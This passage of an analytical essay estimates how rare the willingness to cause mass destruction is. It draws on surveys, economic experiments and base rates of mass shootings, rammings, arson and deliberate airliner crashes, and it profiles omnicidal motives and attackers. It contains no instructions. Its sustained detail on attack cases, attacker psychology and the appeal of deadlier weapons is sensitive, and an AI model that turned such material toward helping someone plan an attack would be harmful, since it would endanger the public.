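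More recently, Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University used AI to ask respondents follow-up questions about their answers. He too found far fewer supporters of political violence than recent polls had, according to IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025).

### Why one in a million is invisible

Suppose that one person in a million would use a mass-destruction capability, and that a survey asks a million people whether they would. Suppose also that 1 per cent answer carelessly, a far lower rate than Pew found, and that half of those say yes. The survey will record about 5,000 false yeses and one true one. The number of false yeses would typically shift by about 70 from one survey to the next by chance alone, so nobody could tell from the survey whether the number of willing people was zero, one or ten.

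Better screening reduces the number of false yeses but still leaves too many. In Mercer's study, removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Even if a researcher could remove 99 per cent of the careless respondents in the example, about 50 false yeses would remain for each true one. Half of the yeses would be genuine only if the share of people answering carelessly fell to about two in a million.

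People also hide their worst wishes. *What is malevolence?* argues that self-reports usually understate dark traits, and that people have more reasons to deny wanting others to suffer than to claim it falsely. The essay allows for about 4 per cent insincere answers, which would still leave about one person in eight who wants to make somebody suffer. This argument is reasonable for a common attitude but not for a very rare one. If every willing person in the example lied, the survey would miss one yes, but careless people would still add 5,000, so the result would be far too high.

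### Paying to destroy other people's money

Some economists have avoided the problems with questionnaires by observing what people do with real money. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants build up unequal sums through betting and arbitrary gifts. Each participant could then anonymously destroy the others' money by giving up between 2 and 25 pence of their own for every pound destroyed. More than 60 per cent did so, and together they destroyed about half of what the group had earned.

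In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed more of the possible reasons for destroying another player's money. Two players each received some money and decided how much of the other's to destroy, and neither could gain from doing so. Players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions when they had no reason to fear retaliation, and in fewer than 10 per cent when the victim could see who was responsible.

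These experiments are good evidence that many people will do a little harm for no material gain, especially if nobody can trace it to them. They don't show that the same people would do great harm, since the sums were small and nobody was physically hurt. Many of the people who burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment seemed to care whether the other person deserved it, so some of the burning was a protest against unfair gifts. Some people may also have destroyed money because the experiment gave them nothing else interesting to do. And because burning was so common, the experiments are evidence about ordinary people, whereas the argument about mass destruction depends on very unusual ones.

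### Button polls

YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked half of a sample of 1,112 American adults to imagine that everyone in the world votes in private by pressing a red or blue button. Everyone survives if more than half press blue, but only the people who pressed red survive if fewer than half do. Sixty-four per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red and 17 per cent were not sure.

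The fifth of Americans who chose red may not have wanted anyone to die. Pressing red guarantees your own survival, and if everybody pressed it, nobody would die. People might choose it because they are afraid, because they don't trust strangers to press blue, or because they assume everyone else will see that red is safe. Pressing red does make it slightly more likely that the blue voters will die, so the answers may indicate how much risk people would take for others, but they can't be used to tell who wants to kill and who only wants to survive.

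The other half of the sample got the same question with purple in place of red and yellow in place of blue. Twenty-four per cent chose purple, and sampling error could explain the difference from the 19 per cent who chose red. Among Republicans, whose party colour is red, 49 per cent chose the button that could save everyone when it was blue and 63 per cent when it was yellow. Among independents, the share was 66 per cent for blue and 52 per cent for yellow. Each of these groups had only about 150 to 200 people, so the differences may be mostly noise.

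To measure the wish to kill, a poll would have to describe a button that gives people no other reason to press it. For example, pressing it might kill a million strangers, while the alternative does nothing. Even then, some people would choose the button as a joke or through carelessness, and they would greatly outnumber those who meant it.

### From attitudes to action

Sincerely wanting destruction is still far from carrying out an attack. In a large national survey, most of the people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it themselves, according to *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*. Someone who says in a survey that society should burn has at most the desire, the first of the four things an attack requires. They may lack access and persistence, and they may lose the desire as soon as they picture the victims.

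Althaus and colleagues point out that technology could narrow this gap. If a powerful AI system did whatever its user asked, acting on a preference might become as quick and abstract as answering a survey. They add that the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably could not have killed the city's people by hand. This is a good reason to take stated attitudes more seriously for something like easy nukes than for a project that takes years. Even joke answers matter somewhat, since they are harmless only because clicking on a survey answer has no effect. But people might behave very differently if they knew the button was real, and researchers can't use a survey to learn whether they would.

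The size of the remaining gap is unknown. The High Chaos group, at five per cent of American adults, is about 13 million people. If one adult in a million would use a mass-destruction capability, there are about 270 such people. Even if all of them belonged to the High Chaos group, they would make up only one in 50,000 of it. The survey results would look the same if the true figure were one in five million, or zero.

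Surveys are more useful for comparisons. If the share of people who say they enjoy destruction doubled in a few years, while the share who claimed to have visited the space station stayed the same, we would have reason to worry that the willing fraction was rising too. Surveys and experiments also suggest that millions of people feel some wish to hurt others, so if hardly anyone would commit mass murder, it must be because very few of them want to go that far or would go through with it.

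## How often do people use the means of mass killing they already have?

Surveys can't detect a wish that only one person in a million has, but mass killings leave a public record. Hundreds of millions of people could already kill many strangers with a gun, a car or a fire, and an airline pilot could kill hundreds. Dividing the number of attacks by the number of people able to carry one out gives the rate at which people use these means. This only approximates the fraction who would use a capability for mass destruction, because it may count attackers who wouldn't destroy a city and miss people who would.

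### Guns

*Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 mass public shootings in the United States in 2025. It counts attacks in public places on several victims chosen at random or for their symbolic value, even if nobody dies. It excludes gang violence and, with at least one exception, terrorism. Each of the 20 attackers was a man acting alone. Together they killed 36 people and injured 97.

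One of the 20 shooters was 16 years old, which leaves 19 adults. The United States has about 270 million adults, so about one in 14 million carried out a mass public shooting in 2025.

The rate varies a lot from year to year. The same database lists 16 shootings in 2023 and six in 2024 (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2025). The average over the three years is 14 a year, or about one for every 19 million adults.

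The count depends even more on the definition used. The FBI counted 34 "active shooter incidents" in 2025, up from 24 the year before, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). Although the FBI's definition is broad enough to include people who only try to shoot others, its count left out the worst school shooting of the year, at a Catholic school in Minneapolis, as Riedman points out in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*. The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database* counts only public shootings that kill at least four people, and lists eight in 2023, three in 2024 and two in 2025. That is an average of about 4.3 a year, or one for every 62 million adults.

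About a third of American adults own a gun, so the rate per gun owner would be roughly three times as high. The rate among all adults is probably more relevant, because most could buy a gun if they wanted one. These counts exclude people whom relatives or police stopped in time, so they underestimate how many people would try.

Peterson and Densley (2026) report in *Trends and Recommendations* that the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but 16 to 26 per cent of its public mass shootings. Its rate per person is roughly five to eight times the rate elsewhere. They also cite research that found more mass shootings in states with more guns and looser gun laws. Access to guns appears to matter, but it would matter much less if everyone who wanted to kill strangers found another way when guns were scarce.

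The figure of one in 14 million covers a single year, while Bostrom gives no period for his guess of one in a million. If 19 different adults committed mass shootings every year, there would be 570 attackers in thirty years, or about one for every 470,000 adults, which is roughly twice Bostrom's rate. Most of these attackers don't come close to killing dozens of people, though, and nobody knows how many would have used a far more destructive weapon if they'd had one.

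### Vehicles and fire

Most adults in rich countries can drive a car into a crowd. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 270 such attacks worldwide between the start of 2013 and July 2025, 85 of them in the United States. The count includes only attacks on the general public, not those on people the driver knew, on soldiers and officials, or on other vehicles. It also leaves out the rammings of Black Lives Matter protesters in 2020, when most hostile drivers seemed to want to intimidate people rather than kill them.

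The United States has about 240 million licensed drivers. Eighty-five attacks in just over twelve and a half years is about 6.8 a year, or one a year for every 36 million drivers. The attacks killed 56 people. Fourteen of them died in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, when a man who claimed allegiance to Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd and then opened fire. Schildkraut and colleagues also count this attack, as a shooting, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

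Organised ideology explains only some of these attacks. *Into the Crowd*, an analysis from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, counts 18 terrorist rammings in North America and Europe between 2014 and March 2025, 15 of them by jihadists. Jenkins and Butterworth found either no known motive or signs of mental disturbance in most of the attacks in rich countries.

There is no equally good count of people who set fires to kill strangers. USA Today's *Mass killings database* (2026) includes fires, but it covers killings in private homes as well as in public. Japan is a useful case because very few people there have guns. At least three arson attacks there since 2008 have each killed more than ten people: 16 at a video parlour in Osaka in 2008, 36 at an animation studio in Kyoto in 2019, and 26 at a clinic in Osaka in 2021. Japan has about 105 million adults, so three attacks in 18 years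 is about one per year for every 630 million adults. This rate is much lower than the rates for guns and cars, partly because it counts only very deadly fires.

### Germanwings and other pilots

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a 27-year-old co-pilot for the airline Germanwings, was flying an Airbus A320 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. About half an hour after take-off, the captain left the cockpit. Lubitz locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the ground. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. The captain rang, knocked, and tried to break down the door, which manufacturers had strengthened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The cockpit recorder picked up Lubitz's breathing, but he said nothing. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

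In its 2016 final report, the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that Lubitz had rehearsed on the flight to Barcelona that morning by briefly selecting the same fatal altitude several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. He had interrupted his pilot training in 2008 because of depression, and returned the next year with a medical certificate that would become invalid if he relapsed. His symptoms returned in December 2014. He saw several doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither Lubitz nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his career and income, and the doctors may have been unsure whether they could break medical confidentiality.

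Airline pilots are vetted, train for years and have regular medical checks, and every one of them has the means to kill a planeload of people. From 1995 to 2024, official investigators agreed that a pilot had deliberately crashed an airliner carrying passengers in only one other case. In 2013 the captain of LAM Mozambique Airlines Flight 470 locked the co-pilot out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the ground, killing 33 people including himself. Four other crashes remain disputed or unresolved, though many experts suspect a pilot was responsible: SilkAir 185 in 1997, EgyptAir 990 in 1999, Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014 and China Eastern 5735 in 2022.

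The training company CAE estimated in 2017 that the world had about 290,000 airline pilots. If the average over those thirty years was 250,000, pilots worked a total of 7.5 million years. The two certain crashes give a rate of one in 3.8 million pilots per year, and including the disputed crashes, for a total of six, gives one in 1.25 million. Two cases are so few that, even without the disputed crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 30 million to one in a million.

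| Attack | Average per year | People with access | Yearly rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US mass public shootings, any number killed, 2023–25 | 14 | 270 million adults | 1 in 19 million |
| US mass public shootings, four or more killed, 2023–25 | 4.3 | 270 million adults | 1 in 62 million |
| US vehicle attacks on the public, 2013–July 2025 | 6.8 | 240 million drivers | 1 in 36 million |
| Japanese arson attacks, more than ten killed, 2008–25 | 0.17 | 105 million adults | 1 in 630 million |
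| Deliberate airliner crashes, undisputed, 1995–2024 | 0.07 | 250,000 pilots | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Deliberate airliner crashes, including disputed cases | 0.2 | 250,000 pilots | 1 in 1.25 million |

Pilots have the highest rate in the table, which is surprising because airlines and doctors have screened them. Chance may partly explain this. But a pilot needs no weapon, hardly any preparation and only a few minutes alone, and never has to look at the victims. A suicidal pilot may also be willing to crash a plane without particularly wanting to kill anyone else, if they don't care that the passengers will die too.

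### Attackers who want to die

Many mass shooters also want to die. Peterson and Densley analysed 202 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2025. Of these, 35.5 per cent died by suicide during the attack and another 20 per cent provoked police into killing them. In Schildkraut and colleagues' count for 2025, five of the 20 attackers killed themselves and police killed another seven.

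The Violence Project, which Peterson and Densley founded, also reports that 69 per cent of shooters had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. This figure is less certain, because researchers rely on what becomes public about an attacker afterwards. Of the 25 most recent attackers in the database, only 11 have a record of being suicidal before the shooting. The others may not have been suicidal, or researchers may not have found the evidence.

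Both figures are far above the share of the general population that is suicidal. But about 13 million American adults seriously consider suicide in a typical year. Even if all 20 shooters in 2025 had been among them, they would have been about one in every 650,000 people in that group.

The most obvious deterrent to an attack is the risk of dying, which doesn't deter people who want to die. Jenkins and Butterworth point to this risk to explain why vehicle attacks haven't become as common as airline hijackings once were, even though nearly everyone can get a car. There were 303 hijackings between 1968 and 1972. No hijackers died in the first two years, but about 18 per cent died in 1972. Hijackings then fell steeply, although universal passenger screening in the US from January 1973 also helped. In the vehicle attacks in their records, which go back to 1964, about 27 per cent of attackers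 died.

This explains well why people who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba stopped hijacking planes. It works less well for mass killers, many of whom expect or want to die. If fear of death or prison were the main deterrent, we would expect far more attacks by the millions of people who are suicidal. Most of them must either not want to kill strangers or be unable to go through with it.

### Does one attack cause another?

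If attackers copy one another, the rates above depend partly on publicity and could rise quickly after a spectacular attack. Sherry Towers and colleagues tested this in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015) by fitting data on American mass killings from 2006 to 2013 with a model in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. They estimated that each mass killing with a gun led to at least 0.3 more on average, and that the effect lasted about 13 days. If that is right, about three in ten of these killings are imitations.

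Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) examined mass killings from the same years and concluded that the clusters looked like what chance would produce. James Alan Fox and colleagues (2021) found that mass public shootings greatly increased news coverage, but that the coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards.

In a 2018 working paper, Michael Jetter and Jay Walker tried to isolate the effect of news coverage on mass shootings. Large natural disasters push shootings off the evening news for unrelated reasons, so the two economists compared periods with and without such disasters. They estimated that an average amount of coverage on ABC's evening news caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or 55 per cent of the total in their data. This design is better suited to showing cause and effect than a search for clusters is. But the total of five or six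 shootings a week is far more than the number of public massacres, so the estimate may be weak evidence about people who set out to kill strangers.

Jenkins and Butterworth think that vehicle attacks are contagious too, and cite three in Germany between December 2024 and March 2025. That isn't much evidence, because Germany had 12 such attacks in the whole period. Even if they had happened at random times, there would be roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding any three of them within ten weeks of each other.

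The evidence for slower imitation is stronger. The Violence Project found that 26 per cent of mass shooters had shown an interest in earlier attacks. Some had studied attacks from years before, which a model covering only the following two weeks would not include. The earlier attacks may have given them a plan rather than a motive, and some might have killed people anyway. Still, the finding fits Bostrom's view that an act becomes more likely once everybody knows about it and can imagine doing it.

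### Why some people expect very few attempts

In *Enlightenment now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) argues that the danger depends on ever smaller groups: only some people want to commit mass murder, only some of them could make an effective weapon, only some of their plots would work, and only some of those would end civilisation rather than do less damage. He has also argued that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would have bombings and mass shootings every day.

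The rates in the table support his claim that the motive is rare, but the sizes of his other groups depend on technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,000 people want to commit mass murder, one in 100 of them has the skill, and one in 100 of those with the skill would succeed. The expected number of successes is 0.8. If new tools gave the skill to one in ten, the expected number would rise to eight, even if the number of people who want to commit mass murder stayed the same.

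In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a post on his blog The Technium, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly proposes that, despite new technology, a person acting alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago. After asking weapons experts, he put the limit in the hundreds. The 19 hijackers of 11 September killed about 150 people each. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, and by Kelly's figures its two bombs killed 100,000 to 400,000, or about one to three deaths per person involved. Kelly thinks that more powerful weapons need more people to build and run them, any of whom might refuse.

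The known cases largely fit Kelly's limit. Lubitz killed 149 other people, a truck driver in Nice killed 86 in 2016, and a man who set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, killed 192 in 2003. But Kelly's ratio for the atomic bombs counts everyone who built them, and only 12 men were aboard the plane that bombed Hiroshima. Thousands of people cooperated to build the Airbus that Lubitz flew, and none of them had to agree to his crashing it. Kelly replies that society makes technologies safer as they spread. Strong cockpit doors were one such safety measure, but the door on Lubitz's plane kept the captain out while Lubitz crashed it.

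In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), the political scientist John Mueller lists about twenty difficult things that a terrorist group would have to do to get and explode a nuclear bomb, including finding corrupt insiders, moving the material undetected and keeping every conspirator loyal. If the group had an even chance of succeeding at each, its chance of doing them all would be about one in a million. Mueller also thinks that governments greatly exaggerate terrorists' numbers and competence. He and the engineer Mark Stewart put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million, even counting the deaths of 11 September.

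Mueller's calculation is a good reason not to expect a terrorist nuclear bomb soon, but a weaker reason to dismiss weapons that would take fewer steps. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, weak but numerous actors have a much better chance of succeeding with those. Groups can also try again after failing and avoid the steps they find hardest.

### The Rees–Pinker wager

In 2017, Pinker backed his view by betting $400, with the winnings to go to charity, against a prediction by the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror", meaning a biological attack or accident, would cause at least a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. They describe the bet in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees most fears a disturbed loner with expertise in biotechnology who doesn't care who becomes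 infected, and he argues that a single success could be too many if the damage spreads around the world.

COVID-19 easily caused a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, and when it came due nobody knew for certain whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. Rees and Pinker agreed to wait. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley found that none had done so, and expected Pinker to win. Pinker told him that this would not settle where the virus came from, and put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent. Rees also thought a leak had come to look more likely.

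We can learn very little about malice from the bet, whoever wins. Rees could win because of an accidental leak, even if nobody wanted to cause a pandemic. If Pinker wins, the yearly risk could still be a few per cent, since a risk that small will usually produce nothing in a short period.

### What a deadlier weapon would change

A rate of attacks that is tolerable with guns could be disastrous with a deadlier weapon. The 20 shooters of 2025 killed 36 people. If each attack had been a hundred times as deadly, they would have killed 3,600. If each attack had killed 100,000 people, the same 20 attackers would have killed two million in one year.

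In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) argues that Pinker may be right that people are becoming less violent, but that technology also lets each remaining attacker do more damage, so the danger depends on which changes faster. Torres likewise argues, in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, that the least violent period in history could also have the greatest potential for catastrophe.

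This reasoning assumes that the same number of people would attack no matter what weapon they had, but many of today's mass killers might not want a deadlier one. More than half of the shooters in Peterson and Densley's data had a direct connection to the place they attacked, and at factories and warehouses all of them did. A man who wants to kill his former colleagues may not want to kill everyone else in the city. Others want people to watch. About a quarter of shooters left behind a manifesto, video or similar material, which makes sense only if somebody survives to look at it. A slow epidemic with no visible culprit would not suit them well, though they could still claim responsibility.

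Attackers often don't choose the deadliest method they already have. Half of the attackers in 2025 used a single handgun, although many Americans can legally buy a rifle. Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that terrorists often prefer difficult bombings to simpler attacks that would kill more people, and concludes that they usually aren't trying to kill as many people as possible. The Violence Project found evidence of significant planning in only 31 per cent of mass shootings, so most of these attackers probably couldn't manage a weapon that took a year to prepare, even if they wanted one.

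Other people might find a deadlier weapon more attractive. Peterson and Densley describe online communities that treat mass shooters as heroes and fixate on how many people they killed. Since 2020, 60 per cent of the shootings in their data have involved assault-style weapons, a share that has risen over time. This may mean that some attackers want higher death tolls. A weapon that worked at a distance could also appeal to people who would never shoot anyone face to face. Extortionists, who have little use for an ordinary massacre, might want one too.

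The rate for ordinary attacks is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people would use a mass-destruction capability. I would guess that a slow, laborious weapon would attract far fewer people than guns do, while a quick, impersonal one might attract more. The pilots' access to aircraft is the closest real example of a quick, impersonal weapon. Their rate is the highest in the table, but it is based on only two undisputed crashes.

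## Who has wanted to destroy humanity or civilisation, and why?

A few people have wanted to wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and some of them have acted on that wish. Most mass killers, by contrast, attack people in one place and show no interest in humanity as a whole. The known cases are too few to estimate what fraction of people would use a capability for mass destruction. They are more useful for studying what leads a person into that group, a question Ćirković thought Bostrom had neglected.

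### Motives and aims

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but lumped together the people who might misuse them. Torres compared two imaginary worlds. In one, almost everybody has access to doomsday weapons, but they are all peaceful. In the other, there is a single weapon that only a quarter of the population can use, but everyone is a psychopath. The second world is more dangerous, although it has fewer weapons.

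*Who shapes global risk*, a review of the subject, identifies two 2018 papers by Torres as major early works. In them, Torres sorts people who might deliberately destroy the world into four types by motive. Apocalyptic believers think the world must end so that something better can follow. Misguided moralists conclude from an ethical theory that humanity ought not to exist. Radical environmentalists think nature needs far fewer people, or none. Idiosyncratic killers have private grievances and want to kill as many people as they can along with themselves.

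Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, adds a second classification based on the person's aim, which may be to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start a global or apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Motive and aim are largely independent. For example, one environmentalist angry about the loss of wildlife may want to end industry, while another who is just as angry may want humans to go extinct.

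Many of the people in Torres's examples have only one of these aims, and often have good reason to reject the others. Someone who wants civilisation to collapse usually wants people to live on afterwards. Someone who wants an apocalyptic war usually expects their own side to win. Someone who wants extinction because it would end all suffering should dread a war or collapse that leaves survivors, who might suffer more than people do now.

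A person can even want destruction without wanting anyone to die. Torres gives the example of Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had a zoning dispute with his town. In 2004 he covered a bulldozer in armour and spent more than two hours knocking down buildings, then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents said that he had tried not to hurt people. Torres asks what a man like that might do if his grudge were against civilisation as a whole.

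A person's aim also affects which weapons they would use. Torres suggests that someone who wants to end suffering would prefer a weapon likely to kill everyone, while an environmentalist would avoid one that also destroyed the natural world. So a person who hates humanity might still refuse to use a particular capability because it would do the wrong kind of damage.

Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that anyone who wants to cause human extinction must be suicidal and also want everyone else to die, and found no notable group that met both conditions. Thirty-nine members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft, but they did not try to kill anyone else. Aum Shinrikyo was ready to kill vast numbers of outsiders but expected its own members to survive. The requirement to be suicidal is slightly too strong, because someone who secretly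 made the whole human race sterile would cause its extinction and could still live to old age.

### People who acted on the wish

In November 1971 two students in Chicago, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, founded a group called R.I.S.E. A police informant remembered that the R, S and E stood for "Reconstruction", "Society" and "Extermination", but had forgotten what the I meant. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001), a catalogue of biological attacks and threats, includes their plot. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that describes the group's six-page manifesto.

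According to the manifesto, humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and the only way to save the environment was to kill everyone except a small group who would live in harmony with nature. Schwandner planned to recruit people who would each choose a mate, until there were eight couples to repopulate the Earth. He and Pera prepared biological agents and planned to poison Chicago's water supply. Police arrested them in January 1972, before they could carry out an attack. The two fled to Cuba, where they were imprisoned. Schwandner apparently died there, and Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment.

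Newspapers treated the pair as incompetent, but according to the case study they produced some agents that could have caused grave harm. Even so, poisoning one city would have left nearly all of humanity alive. Estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive range from about 150 people to 40,000 (Torres, 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*). If Schwandner had got exactly what he wanted, the sixteen survivors might have been too few, and he could have caused the extinction he was trying to avoid.

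Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is a clearer case of someone who wanted civilisation to collapse but people to survive. He hoped for a revolution against the "economic and technological basis" of society, and thought it might take decades and might not need violence. Police arrested him in 1996 for his bombings, and he died in prison in 2023. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that brought down technological civilisation. That seems likely, since he gave up his freedom for bombings that achieved much less.

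James Lee also blamed humanity for ruining the planet, but he wanted births to stop. In September 2010 he entered the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington with a gun and explosives and took hostages. He demanded that the channel broadcast programmes about how to "reverse human civilization" and stop people having children. After several hours of negotiation he aimed his gun at a hostage, and police snipers shot him dead. Torres guesses that Lee would have used a device that made everyone sterile, and he might have, but his demands were about television programmes.

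Torres makes a similar guess about Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999 before killing themselves. They had meant to kill many more. They brought propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed to explode. Harris had also written in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind and that no one should survive. It is hard to know how much weight to give the journal, because an angry teenager may write that everyone should die while thinking mainly of the people at his school, and Harris never had to choose between attacking his school and killing everyone.

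On 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and destroyed the clinic's building, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation* reported that four other people were hurt, but no patients were at the clinic that day and all the embryos survived.

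In one of the recordings he left on a website, Bartkus said, "Basically I'm anti-life," according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). The FBI described his writings as nihilistic and opposed to having children. ASIS International reported that he believed procreation only exposes more people to future suffering and death.

Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a 32-year-old who shared Bartkus's beliefs, had sent him large quantities of chemicals for explosives and spent two weeks at his home, where the two ran experiments in a garage. Bartkus had also used an AI chatbot to research explosives. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, but the Polish authorities detained him and sent him back. He died in custody in Los Angeles that June, before trial.

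Bartkus thought that life should not continue, but his bomb could do almost nothing to end it. He behaved much like an ordinary terrorist, choosing a symbolic target and leaving an explanation for others to hear. He attacked on a Saturday when there were no patients, so it is unclear whether he wanted to kill anyone else. We also can't tell whether he would have used a weapon that killed everybody. At the time of Park's arrest, investigators had not said whether Bartkus had meant to die.

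### Arguments for extinction

Almost all the philosophers who share some of Bartkus's beliefs reject what he did. Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for the view that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Torres separates the process of going extinct, which might involve billions of violent deaths, from the state of being extinct, in which nobody exists to suffer. Most pro-extinctionists approve only of the state, and many explicitly forbid any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short.

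The best-known argument comes from the philosopher David Benatar, who defends antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. He thinks that when someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because there is nobody to miss it. He concludes that it is always better never to have been born. Critics ask why the absence of pain should count in favour of non-existence if the absence of pleasure doesn't count against it. But even if the argument works, it applies to people who don't exist yet and doesn't justify killing those who do. Benatar rejects "killing-extinction" and accepts only "dying-extinction", in which people freely stop having children.

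Supporters of efilism, which is named after "life" spelled backwards, think that animals' lives also contain too much pain to be worth continuing, and that all sentient life should end. The Justice Department said that Bartkus also held "pro-mortalism", which it explained as the belief that non-existence is best. These views are closer than Benatar's to a reason for killing, because they imply that it would be better if existing lives ended. But someone can think an empty world would be better without believing that one person may impose it on everyone else, and most people who discuss these ideas reject violence.

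Another argument for destroying humanity began as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart asked what this theory would imply for a ruler who had a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer in the future unless the ruler uses it, so the theory seems to require the ruler to become a "benevolent world-exploder". Smart thought that this would obviously be wicked, and concluded that there must be something wrong with the theory.

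The ruler's weapon is unlike any real one, because it causes no pain and leaves no survivors. A plague or a nuclear war would cause enormous suffering and might leave millions alive in misery. A negative utilitarian therefore has strong reasons to oppose both. Smart's conclusion also depends on a strong version of the theory. If happiness counts for something, even less than suffering, killing everyone could be wrong because of the happiness it would prevent.

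Other moral theories have a similar problem. Torres, posting on the forum LessWrong as philosophytorres (2017), described a list of people with omnicidal urges in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replied that classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, might recommend killing all of us to spread well-being beyond Earth. He suggested that Torres check whether Torres's own morality implied that killing everyone would be right, and guessed that somebody could make a case that it did. Many harmless philosophers hold theories with unwelcome implications, so such an implication isn't evidence of intent.

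Not everyone who wants humanity to disappear rejects violence. The Gaia Liberation Front, an environmentalist group, calls humanity a "cancer" and urges a lone individual or a small band to exterminate it. But the group's statement of purpose is subtitled "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating poor children, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it. The better-known Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the same goal but rejects violence and coercion.

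### Why terrorists rarely want extinction

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines terrorists who want to cause human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation. It concludes that they are a small and distinct subset of terrorists. Most terrorists want to change what other people do, so they need those people to survive. For example, someone who bombs a building to change their country's abortion law needs the country to still have a legal system.

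Many groups also want to rule a territory or protect a community. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have united Ireland by destroying humanity. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to survive them. This reasoning applies less clearly to Islamic State, which wanted to govern the Middle East but also expected a final battle and the end of the world. Such a group might accept much more destruction than ordinary nationalists would, though Islamic State still expected its own side to win.

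Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could lead a group to seek destruction on this scale: extreme environmentalism, strong negative utilitarianism, and "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to bring in a better one. Many followers of cathartic utopianism expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others think that everyone will die but something immortal will remain. The dangerous followers are those who think they must start the destruction themselves, because the rest are generally content to prepare and wait.

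Very few people who expect the end of the world try to cause it. Torres cites a 2010 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 41 per cent of Americans, or nearly 100 million adults, said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 survey, 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan and 68 per cent in Turkey expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to return in their lifetime. Torres worries that climate change and the loss of species will produce more apocalyptic movements and violent environmentalists, which is plausible. But because so many believers are peaceful, we could infer little from a rise in apocalyptic belief about how many people would be willing to try to cause the end of the world.

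Kallenborn and Ackerman also think that groups have a problem individuals don't. People may join an ordinary terrorist organisation because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the destruction of the world for those reasons. Every member generally has to share the unusual belief, and any of them might change their mind or talk to the police. These obstacles would disappear if one person could do the whole job alone, and they are weaker when like-minded people can easily find one another. According to OPB, Park appeared to post often in an antinatalist forum on Reddit.

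Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of individuals among the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. They infer this from the diversity of human beliefs and the law of large numbers, so their argument has the same gap as Bostrom's. Their claim is also far more modest than his. If that handful were eight people, they would be one in a billion, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

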